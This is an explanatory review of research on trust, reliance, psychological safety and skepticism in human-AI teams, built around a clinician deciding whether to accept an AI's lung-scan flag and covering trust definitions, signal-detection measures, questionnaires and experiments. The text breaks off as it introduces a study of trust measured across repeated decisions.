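# Trust, psychological safety and skepticism in human-AI teams

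## What it means to accept or reject a signal from an AI partner

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate on a task. Research on such teams draws on older work on automation in cockpits, ships and control rooms, and on trust between people who work together. Much of it examines how a person decides what to do with a recommendation, warning or objection from an AI system. The decision depends on the content of the output, how far the person trusts the system, and what other people will think of someone who follows or overrules it.

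Suppose a clinician reads a chest scan and considers it normal, but an AI system given the same images marks a small spot in the right lung as a possible tumour. A colleague sitting next to her can see both the mark and her response. The clinician can accept the flag by ordering a follow-up scan or reject it by signing the scan off as normal. She can first enlarge the image or compare it with last year's, but she still has to choose afterwards.

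### The team and the signal

The definition of a human-AI team given above follows the one in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report that a US expert committee wrote largely with military operations in mind. The committee requires that any team member, human or not, do work that is interdependent with the others' work and have some autonomy in doing it. A soldier's map or helmet doesn't qualify, however much the soldier depends on it. The scan system arguably does, since it produces its flag without being asked and the final reading can depend on both its findings and the clinician's.

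Some researchers dislike the word "teammate" for software. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman expects it to mislead and disappoint users, and he prefers terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals. The National Academies committee discusses his objection and replies that thinking in terms of teams draws attention to coordination and mutual back-up, and that team members need not have equal authority. The dispute changes little for the scan, because on either view the clinician makes the decision and is responsible for it.

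An AI partner is an AI system that contributes recommendations, warnings or objections to work it shares with people. A signal is any of its outputs that a person can accept, reject or check. For example, a mark that the AI places on an image of a lung is a signal, and so is a notice that the image is too blurred to read.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Researchers who write about trust in AI most often take their definition from one of two papers, according to *Trust Us*, an analysis of how the two fit together. The older paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is about people and defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting person must be willing because they expect the other party to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that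 party. Mayer and colleagues limited the definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extended the idea of trust to machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation, so researchers can study trust in a scan-reading system without first settling whether the system has a will. That trust may rest on judgments of ability and reliability (cognitive trust) or on felt warmth and care (affective trust).

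An attitude differs slightly from a willingness, and Lee and See place both in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The clinician believes that the system catches most small tumours, so she feels she can count on it. She therefore intends to follow its flags, and she orders the follow-up scan. Trust in Lee and See's sense is her feeling that she can count on the system. The willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is closer to her intention. *Trust Us* proposes that people form this intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive.

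Ordering the scan is a further step called reliance, which neither definition counts as trust. A person relies on the AI by acting on its signal, whether or not they trust it. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Mayer and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of risk. Being willing to be vulnerable involves no risk, and a person takes the risk only by acting.

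People can therefore trust a system without relying on it. The clinician may think the system excellent and still sign off the scan despite its flag, because she has forty more to read before her shift ends and the follow-up request takes ten minutes. Lee and See note that people may not rely on automation when they have too little time or when using it seems more effort than it is worth. They also list self-confidence, alongside trust, as an influence on behaviour, and a clinician who trusts the system may trust her own reading of the scan more. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person acts on trust only when it exceeds the risk she sees in the situation, apart from anything to do with the other party. If the likely next step is a biopsy, a clinician may reject a flag for a frail patient that she would accept for a stronger one, even though she trusts the system equally in both cases.

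People can also rely on a system they don't trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. A hospital could create this situation by requiring a follow-up for every flagged scan. Convenience can have the same effect. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI systems they doubted, partly because nobody would judge them for asking.

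Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who may act as if he trusts a co-worker whom he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the co-worker for harming him. The employee therefore has little to fear. In the scan case, the clinician herself faces the threat, because she will have to explain her decision if she overrules the flag and the spot turns out to be cancer.

Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. The National Academies committee observed that many studies concerned with system performance define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) objects that some researchers measure behaviour when they mean to measure an attitude. A researcher who counted only accepted flags would record a clinician who follows the system out of worry as one who trusts it. A questionnaire would reveal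 her doubt, but *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) notes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment. To assess her judgment, a researcher has to know how the system performed and what she did.

### The colleague in the room

Trust in the AI system concerns the clinician and the system, while her colleague's presence adds a social risk. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined team psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking" and described it as confidence that the team "will not embarrass, reject, or punish someone for speaking up". Part of the risk is that someone who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent, sometimes in front of the people who influence promotions. Edmondson treated the belief as a property of the whole team, part of its climate. For an individual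 clinician, it means expecting that she can question, object or admit error without anyone embarrassing or punishing her.

Accepting the flag and rejecting it both carry this risk. If she accepts it, she concedes in front of her colleague that a machine may have caught something she missed. If she rejects it and a tumour is found later, he will remember the flag. His presence could push her either way, and she may not know which answer he would think less of. *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, 2023) proposes that team members will trust the same AI to different degrees, depending on their understanding of it, their experience and their general readiness to trust. So he may consider the system the best reader in the department while she considers it a nuisance.

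In Edmondson's account, psychological safety involves trust between people but goes beyond it. Trust in an AI partner is even more distinct from psychological safety, because it concerns the system rather than the people around it. A clinician who thinks poorly of the system may feel free to tell her colleague so, or she may keep quiet.

### Four outcomes

Whether she was right to accept or reject the flag depends on what the spot is, and usually nobody can be sure of that until a later scan or a biopsy. There are four possible outcomes, because the signal can be correct or wrong and the person can accept or reject it.

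Researchers use several sets of terms for accepting and rejecting an AI's signal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on more than one kind of data, uses "adherence" when the person follows the advice and "override" when they go against it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses an older scheme that starts from the person's first judgment and records whether the advice changed it.

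| The flag | The clinician | Result | Name by action | Name by change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: the spot is a tumour | Accepts | She finds a tumour that she had missed | Correct adherence | Correct AI reliance |
| Correct: the spot is a tumour | Rejects | The tumour goes untreated for now | Detrimental override | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong: the spot is harmless | Accepts | The patient has a needless follow-up | Detrimental adherence | Over-reliance |
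| Wrong: the spot is harmless | Rejects | The patient goes home, rightly | Corrective override | Correct self-reliance |

The two sets of names match here only because the clinician had already judged the scan to be normal. If she had spotted the tumour before the mark appeared, her order for a follow-up would have agreed with the flag but might not have been influenced by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* leaves such cases out of its four outcomes because an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. An observer can detect reliance when the person and the AI initially disagree, so most studies of reliance have people decide in more than one step. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

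A clinician can make the right decision on a scan without judging whether the AI's flag is correct. One who rejects every flag will be right whenever the flag is wrong, and one who accepts every flag from an accurate system will usually be right. Raees and Papangelis therefore use a stricter standard, "appropriate reliance", which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people often cannot make that distinction, and that researchers too often conflate reliance with decision quality.

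The meaning of "reliance" varies between papers. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, use it to cover both following advice and overriding it. In the narrower sense of acting on the AI's signal, a clinician who overrides the signal and signs off the scan has not relied on the AI.

### The same act for different reasons

The four outcomes leave out what the clinician thinks of the system. Her trust, whether high or low, is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Low trust is not a fault in itself, since low trust in a poor system is calibrated. It also doesn't have to involve suspicion. Someone who fears that an intruder has tampered with the system may be in a different state of mind from someone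 who sees no reason to count on it, and the National Academies committee wants researchers to measure distrust separately from trust.

| | She accepts the flag | She rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | She counts on the system and follows it. This is calibrated trust if the system is as reliable on such scans as she thinks, and overtrust if it is less so. | She counts on the system in general, but she has checked this flag and found good reason to reject it, or she has no time to act on it. |
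| Low trust | She doubts the flag but follows it because rejecting it could bring blame (defensive compliance). Or a rule obliges her to follow it, or her own check has borne it out. | She has checked this flag and found good reason to reject it (a justified rejection), or she rejects nearly everything the system marks (blanket skepticism). |

Her colleague can see which column she is in, but not which row, or which of the reasons within a cell is hers. In the left-hand column, a clinician who overtrusts the system orders the follow-up scan, and so does one who thinks the flag is nonsense but does not want to be the person who ignored it. Both fill in the same form and leave the same entry in the patient's record. To tell them apart, her colleague would have to know what each would do under other conditions. If nobody were watching and the flag were not recorded, the defensive clinician would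 probably sign off the original scan, while the overtrusting one would still order the follow-up.

The right-hand column has the same difficulty. One clinician compares the spot with last year's scan, recognises an old scar and dismisses the flag. Another dismisses it because she dismisses all flags. If the spot is harmless, both have made a corrective override, and the colleague can't tell them apart from this scan unless she happened to notice the old image on the first clinician's screen. The difference emerges only over many scans that include both correct and wrong flags. A person with discriminating skepticism checks signals and rejects wrong ones more often than correct ones, while a person with blanket skepticism rejects both at nearly the same high rate.

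"Blanket skepticism" and "defensive compliance" are descriptive labels, and studies often use other terms for related concepts. Terms for rejection include under-reliance, disuse and algorithm aversion, while those for acceptance include over-reliance, misuse, complacency and automation bias. Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Their example of inappropriate trust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

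These names do not correspond exactly to the labels. Raees and Papangelis use under-reliance to mean rejecting correct advice, so a single mistaken rejection counts as under-reliance but does not amount to blanket skepticism. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, whatever the motive, so it covers both the frightened clinician and the overtrusting one when the spot is harmless. When the spot is a tumour, the frightened clinician's decision counts as correct adherence, even though she thought the flag was wrong.

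## How trust in an AI partner forms

A clinician who starts using a new scan-reading system must decide how much to rely on it before she has seen it read many scans. She may know how accurate it was in a trial, and the head of radiology may have recommended it. She judges the system from evidence like this, and her judgment affects how willing she is to let a patient's treatment depend on its flags.

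### From evidence to willingness

Trust in an AI system can rest on evidence about how the system reasons or how well it performs. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust "intrinsic" when it comes from the system's reasoning. It forms when a person understands how the system reached its output and finds that the process matches their own idea of good reasoning. For example, a clinician may learn that the system marked a spot on a scan because of its ragged edge, which she was trained to look for. A patient who has no idea how to read a scan can't form this kind of trust, however simple the explanation.

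"Extrinsic" trust comes from results. Patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses without following her reasoning, and people can trust an AI system in the same way. An expert can vouch for the system, although the expert may have nothing to lose if it fails. Records from everyday use show how it handles real cases, but nobody controls which cases come up. Developers can also choose test cases to check, for example, whether the system works equally well for patients of different races, but these rarely match the cases the system will handle later.

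According to the National Academies committee, reputation also affects trust. It spreads through formal reports and gossip, so a clinician may have an opinion of an AI system before she uses it. She also has a general readiness or reluctance to trust. One framework the committee describes separates this disposition from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned from experience.

People sometimes trust an AI system for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Jacovi and colleagues mention a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. They call trust "warranted" only if the system's real capability causes it, and they propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, something other than capability caused it. Warranted trust is close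 to calibrated trust, but a person can have one without the other. For example, a clinician might trust an excellent system to the right degree, but only because its screens look expensive, and she would go on trusting it after an update made it worse.

Mayer and colleagues hold that people judge how trustworthy someone is by ability, benevolence and integrity. *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) applies these judgments to teams. Ability covers task competence and skill in working with others. Integrity covers credibility, fairness, moral standards and consistency, while benevolence is concern and goodwill towards the team. Members can judge a newcomer's ability from a track record and integrity by their own sense of fairness. Benevolence takes longer to judge because members first need some contact and emotional attachment.

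Of ability, integrity and benevolence, ability applies most easily to an AI partner. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of trust questionnaires, treats integrity as whether a system operates fairly and in line with its user's goals. An AI scan reader that flagged extra spots because its maker also sold follow-up scans would lack integrity, even if it never missed a tumour. Benevolence is the hardest to apply, because an AI system wishes its user neither well nor ill. The nearest equivalent is the purpose its designers gave it. The National Academies committee considers it important that AI systems convey information about their performance, process and purpose, which correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. It also expects people to sometimes distrust a system that performs well, because the system acts on information they don't have and its goals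 seem to differ from theirs.

Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, a clinician who thinks well of the system trusts it only if she is willing to be vulnerable to it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this requires her to see that a bad outcome is possible and would be bad for her. If she is certain that a scan is normal and would sign it off whatever the AI marked, she is not making herself vulnerable to the AI. Her willingness can also vary by task. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones. A clinician might likewise follow the system on adults' lungs but ignore it on children's, because its developers trained it on few scans of children.

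### Cognitive and affective trust

In a 1995 paper on cooperation between people in organizations, McAllister distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on ability and reliability, from affective trust. Georganta and Ulfert describe affective trust as faith in another person's intentions. It grows out of emotional ties and a belief that the other person feels the same. A team can have high cognitive trust in a new member, but affective trust usually needs prolonged contact. Once formed, affective trust tends to survive errors and short-term problems better than cognitive trust does.

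Glikson and Woolley applied the distinction between cognitive and affective trust to machines in a 2020 review of research on human trust in AI. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) draw on that review and related work to connect cognitive trust in AI with reliability and transparency, and affective trust with human likeness and tangibility (whether people can see or touch the system). On this view, people are more likely to form affective trust in a robot with a face than in a system that appears only as a mark on an image. Georganta and Ulfert, citing the same review, note that people may feel less sure of their judgment when assessing an AI's competence than a person's, and that bias or scepticism may affect their trust for reasons unrelated to the system's quality.

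Researchers disagree about whether benevolence and integrity belong to affective or cognitive trust. Shang and colleagues found that one earlier study had counted both as affective and another had counted both as cognitive. To address this, they asked people to rate human and AI agents on 33 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "unreliable" and "reliable" or "apathetic" and "empathetic". The agents appeared in short written scenarios about medical diagnosis, self-driving taxis, personal training and tutoring. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike, to the responses of 151 participants.

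The items formed two groups, cognitive and affective. The cognitive group included "reliable" and "competent", along with "honest" and "fair", which describe integrity. The affective group included "empathetic", "caring" and "patient". The researchers dropped six word pairs that did not fit either group clearly enough, including those for "benevolent", "well-intentioned" and "sincere". Benevolence as Mayer and colleagues understood it may therefore belong partly to both kinds of trust. The two groups had a correlation of 0.78, so people who rated an agent as competent usually rated it as caring too. Cognitive trust predicted overall trust in the agent much more strongly than affective trust did.

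In a later experiment, Shang and colleagues tested how competence and warmth combine to affect trust. They used ChatGPT to write conversations in which an AI assistant helped someone with a Wi-Fi fault and a personal conflict. Each of the 168 participants read one of four versions, in which the assistant's replies conveyed high or low competence and high or low warmth. Warmth made little difference to overall trust in the competent assistant but raised trust in the less competent one. This pattern appeared when the researchers compared the four versions but not when they used participants' own trust ratings in place of the versions, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, warmth adds most to trust in the systems least able to justify that trust. Shang and colleagues recommend using emotional means of building trust only for systems that are already reliable and accurate.

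### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Affective trust involves faith in someone's intentions, and an AI that reads scans has no intentions. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986. People rely on a stool to hold their weight, and if it breaks they may be hurt or annoyed, but they have no reason to feel betrayed. In this debate, "reliance" means counting on something without regard to its motives. It is a state of mind, unlike reliance in the sense of acting on an AI's signal.

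*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to argue that nobody can trust an AI. Ryan was responding to a 2019 proposal by a European Commission expert group that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as its makers. He breaks trust between people into several conditions. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it doesn't happen. For example, if a friend promises to climb Everest with him, Ryan can't be confident in the friend if he never keeps such promises, or think him competent if he is sincere but unfit. An AI can meet all these conditions, since the clinician can be confident in the scan reader, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes.

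Ryan's remaining conditions concern betrayal and motive, and philosophers disagree about them. A "rational" account treats trust as a prediction about what someone will do, regardless of motive. An AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan argues that a prediction without concern for motive is only reliance. An "affective" account requires the trusted party to act from goodwill, which an AI can't do because it has no emotions. A "normative" account requires a commitment to do what one ought to do, and Ryan thinks an AI doesn't meet this requirement because nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. He worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users.

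Lee and See's definition avoids the problem because it doesn't mention motive, so the clinician's attitude to the scan reader counts as trust. It also allows trust to involve feeling. The National Academies committee concludes that analyses since 2004 have consistently found that trust in technology involves both analytic and affective processes. But Ryan could answer that Lee and See use "trust" for what he calls reliance. Their definition would arguably cover a person's attitude to a stool that might not hold them. It doesn't explain why someone might feel wronged by a machine, or whether that feeling could be justified.

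Jacovi and colleagues point out that people treat AI systems as if they had intentions, and they think "reliance" is a poor name for the resulting attitude. In their account, a person always trusts an AI to keep a particular "contract", an explicit or implicit commitment about what it will do. They take the idea from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's work on trust and commitment. A person trusts a system to keep a contract if she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. For an AI that reads medical scans, one contract might be to catch nearly all tumours above a certain size, and another to work equally well for men and women.

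The contract also explains how someone can reasonably trust a system with a poor overall record. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model whose answers are right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows which kinds of case the model tends to get right, a person can trust it on those cases and ignore it on the rest, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

In this account, a broken contract takes the place of betrayal, since a system can break one without meaning to. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. However, they accept that the AI has no real intent, so the belief that distinguishes trust from reliance is false. If one clinician thinks of the scan reader as a colleague and another thinks of it as software, only the first trusts it by their definition, even if both expect the same of it and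 follow the same flags. Someone may also count on a system mainly because she trusts the company behind it. Jacovi and colleagues class this as trust between people and leave it out of their model, along with her character and past experience.

Trust in a contract can also be unfounded. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a person's beliefs about what an AI will do may be unrelated to how trustworthy it is. A clinician, for example, might believe in a commitment that the system can't keep or that its maker never gave.

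Other replies question whether trust needs goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by the philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, in which being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. On this account, an AI has obligations because it has functions, some from its designers' intentions and some from a history of successful performance. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* objects that critics such as Ryan apply standards from human relationships to a very different setting without defending that step. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh allows for "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to people as social partners. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced and may deceive people about what AI can do.

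Calling the clinician's attitude trust or reliance makes little difference to predicting what she will do with a flag, because the attitude influences her either way. Ryan's objection matters more for affective trust. Test results can justify her confidence in the scan reader's ability, but no test could justify a belief that it cares about her. At most, she could find evidence that the people who made it care about her.

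### A new teammate called Dawn

Georganta and Ulfert tested whether people feel less affective trust in a new AI teammate than in a new human one. In their online experiment, 127 people imagined that they were marketing experts at a publishing company, each in a five-member team planning an author's book release and tour. The participants' average age was 24, about three-quarters were students and more than half were German.

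Participants read profiles of their teammates and learned that the project was going well. Then the team's data analyst unexpectedly moved to another project, and a replacement called Dawn joined. Dawn was an AI for 59 participants and a human for the other 68. Apart from that label, Dawn's profile was the same for both groups. It mentioned an award for data analysis, accurate predictions and good feedback from former colleagues.

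Participants rated Dawn's trustworthiness and their own cognitive and affective trust on scales from 1 to 5. To measure trust behaviour, Georganta and Ulfert asked them how the team should share out its tasks and how it should respond if the author wanted a different tour. Letting a supervisor assign the tasks, for example, counted as low trust, while deciding as a team counted as high trust.

| Measure | AI teammate | Human teammate | Result |
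|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 | Lower for the AI (p = 0.011) |
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 | 4.28 | No significant difference (p = 0.767) |
| Affective trust | 3.58 | 4.02 | Lower for the AI (p < 0.01) |
| Trust behaviour | Counts of choices, no mean for each group | Counts of choices, no mean for each group | No significant difference for low-, medium- or high-trust options |

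Georganta and Ulfert had expected lower scores for the AI on all four measures. They suggest that participants judged Dawn's competence from the profile, which was the same in both groups. As for affective trust, participants may have seen the AI as an outsider, too unlike the rest of the team to show care.

Average cognitive trust was similar in both groups and near the top of the scale, so the label "AI" did not noticeably lower people's confidence in a colleague whom the profile described as competent. The experiment can't show what happens when an AI's ability is in doubt, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the groups were equal.

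The behavioural result is weaker. The average score was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so participants mostly chose the low-trust options whoever Dawn was. Their choices also barely correlated with their trust ratings. The published example options concern how the team should organize itself, and someone could want a supervisor to assign the tasks for reasons unrelated to Dawn. Georganta and Ulfert acknowledge that they measured intentions rather than behaviour in a working team.

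The finding of lower affective trust is clearer, though the questions may have contributed to it. One item, which McAllister wrote for human colleagues, is about whether "my team members" will want to listen to the participant's difficulties. Some participants may have answered with the whole team in mind. Others may have given a low score because the idea of software wanting to listen seemed strange. The AI's average was still above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not rule out an emotional side to working with it.

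Participants never worked with Dawn or saw it make a mistake, and they had nothing to lose if it failed. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk, so by their standard the participants reported how they expected to feel about a teammate rather than trust itself. Affective trust also had little time to develop during a few minutes of reading. Georganta and Ulfert list the lack of interaction and the short duration among their study's limitations, and call for longer studies of real teams.

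Working with a system gives people evidence that a profile can't provide. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, spent two years developing an AI assistant with manufacturing workers. They told one worker that its speech recognition worked best when he used phrases such as "right now", which linked his words to his actions on video. He asked for a list of such phrases to use on purpose. Watkins and colleagues present this as an example of building trust, although they did not measure his trust before and after. The example does illustrate directability, the National Academies committee's term for a person's ability to influence the system. The committee wants researchers to study directability alongside transparency. Watkins and colleagues also think that people can work well with a system they doubt if they can act on their doubts,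 for example by viewing its logs or editing the data it stores.

### Trust questionnaires

Most of what researchers know about trust as an attitude comes from questionnaires. A review cited in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* counted 30 separate scales for trust in technology, plus many single questions written for individual studies. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* found that researchers often don't build a definition of trust into their experiments, which makes the results hard to compare and easy to overstate.

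The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. They grouped words that people associated with trust in machines and turned them into 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension.

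The scale had been in use for more than 20 years with relatively little validation before the 2025 study tested it with short written scenarios. In the first experiment, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app that performed well or badly. In the second, another 270 read about systems that acted with high or low integrity, with a flight-booking app replacing the medical one. In every case, people trusted the better system more, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system, even after accounting for age, gender, education, general readiness to trust and which version they had read about.

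Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly while someone is working, so the researchers also made a short form. It asks whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. They tested it on two new groups, of 182 and 180 people, and half the participants answered the long form for comparison. The short form distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. A researcher could use it to follow a clinician's trust through a day of scans. Both forms still need to be tested against people's behavior, since the 2025 study measured only intentions.

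The short form contains no statement about integrity, because those statements contributed less to the scale's reliability and validity. People still gave lower scores to systems with low integrity, so the loss may be small. The short form's three statements are also all positive, so they can't measure distrust if it is a separate attitude, as the National Academies committee suspects. In the full scale, the answers fell into two related groups that may reflect trust and distrust, though the split could also result from the negative wording of some statements.

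The 2025 study also asked people how readily they trust other humans and machines. Readiness to trust machines was usually related to trust in the system, while readiness to trust humans mostly was not. The scale therefore seems to measure more than a general faith in others extended to the system. But the scale began with words about machines, and its statements mainly concern confidence, reliability and deception. None of the three statements in the short form mentions warmth or care, so a clinician who regards the scan reader as a good instrument and one who has grown fond of it could give the same answers.

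Questionnaires for human colleagues ask about care, which is awkward to rate in an AI and may have affected the ratings of Dawn. The final scale by Shang and colleagues avoids statements about what the AI wants. It uses adjective pairs that people can apply to a human or an AI, 18 for cognitive trust and 9 for affective trust. When the researchers compared two chatbots' replies to a lonely user, the warmer one scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale. The affective scale can thus measure a response to warmth that a questionnaire about reliability might record only as confidence. The researchers developed the scale with AI agents that provided a service, such as tutoring, and leave its use with AI teammates to later research.

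## How trust changes which signals a person accepts

A clinician who comes to trust a scan-reading system more will probably accept more of its flags. Her patients benefit if most of the extra flags mark real tumours, but not if she is just ordering follow-up scans for old scars. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a single acceptance rate, so they need one rate for correct signals and another for wrong ones.

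### Sensitivity and criterion

Let H be the proportion of correct signals that a person accepts, and F the proportion of wrong signals they accept. These rates come from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell something real from background noise. A clinician judging an AI's flags, for example, has to tell the correct flags from the wrong ones.

In the basic version of the theory, every flag seems more or less plausible to her. Correct flags seem more plausible on average, but her impressions vary, so correct and wrong flags form two overlapping bell curves. She accepts a flag if it seems plausible enough to pass her cut-off. Two quantities describe her judgment:

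- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that when sensitivity is zero, the observer can't tell a real signal from noise. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, which is positive when a person leans towards rejecting signals and negative when she leans towards accepting them.

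Suppose the clinician accepts 50% of correct flags and 16% of wrong ones. Her d' is about 1 and her c is about 0.5. A year later she trusts the system more and accepts 84% of correct flags and 50% of wrong ones. Her c has fallen to about −0.5 because she accepts flags more readily, but her d' is still about 1 because she is no better at telling correct flags from wrong ones. She now follows up many tumours she would have missed before, but also about three times as many harmless spots as before.

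Trust can easily have this effect, because believing that a system is usually right doesn't help anyone recognise when it is wrong. The clinician needs information about the case, such as last year's scan, or more knowledge of lungs to do that. More trust could even reduce her sensitivity if it led her to stop looking at the old scans.

The two quantities also distinguish two kinds of skepticism. A person with blanket skepticism has low H and low F, which means a high criterion and a sensitivity near zero, while a person with discriminating skepticism has a sensitivity clearly above zero.

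The formulas fail if someone accepts all or none of the signals of one kind, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people judging whether images show a hazard, uses a common correction. It replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With this correction, a clinician who accepts all 20 correct flags would have an H of 97.5%. The study also measures bias with β instead of c, where β equals e raised to the power c × d'.

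*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews, to estimate how people respond to correct and wrong advice. When their own answer differed from the AI's, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time (H) and wrong advice 20% of the time (F). They were poor at telling good advice from bad (d' of about 0.4) and mostly kept their first answer (c of about 0.6).

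That caution lowered accuracy, because the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. If the question has only two possible answers, these acceptance rates give about 52 right answers in 100 disagreements, while always following the AI would give 62. Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These figures give a sensitivity of about 0.5, barely higher than before, but the criterion drops to about −0.3.

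The second procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary AI advice to poor discrimination and too little reliance. Judging by the averages, too little reliance seems to account for most of the gap, although averages can hide differences between datasets.

### One hundred signals

Accepting more signals helps only if the AI is accurate enough. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 signals, of which 80 are correct. When a person rejects a signal, she judges the case herself and is right 60% of the time.

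If she accepts 10% of all signals regardless of quality, she accepts 8 correct ones and 2 wrong ones. She works out the other 90 cases herself and gets 54 right, for a total of 62. If she accepts 95% of all signals, she gets 76 right from those and 3 from the five cases she works out herself, for a total of 79.

If she can tell signals apart and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, she gets 72 cases right by accepting signals. She rejects 24 signals and gets 14.4 of those cases right on average, for a total of 86.4.

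| Signals accepted | d' | c | Correct outcomes if 80 signals are correct | Correct outcomes if 40 signals are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all | 0 | 1.3 | 62 | 58 |
| 95% of all | 0 | −1.6 | 79 | 41 |
| 90% of correct, 20% of wrong | 2.1 | −0.2 | 86.4 | 67.2 |

With only 40 correct signals, accepting nearly everything becomes the worst policy. A person who can't tell correct signals from incorrect ones should accept them when the AI is right more often than she is after a rejection, and reject them when it is right less often. The AI's accuracy differs from hers by 20 percentage points in both columns, so each additional signal she accepts adds or subtracts 0.2 correct outcomes on average. Calibrated trust would help her choose between the first two policies but wouldn't enable her to follow the third.

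The example assumes that her chance of being right after a rejection is 60% whether the rejected signal was correct or wrong. In practice, the cases that mislead an AI may also be hard for people. The assumption also requires that she can reject a signal and still reach the same answer on her own. If rejecting a flag means giving the opposite answer, every rejected correct flag produces an error. The totals with 80 correct signals are then 26, 77 and 88, so indiscriminate rejection does far more damage.

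### Trust from one decision to the next

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured trust repeatedly while people worked with an AI. In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option school science questions. In another, doctors chose among four diagnoses for fictitious patients. Working alone, the first group was right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

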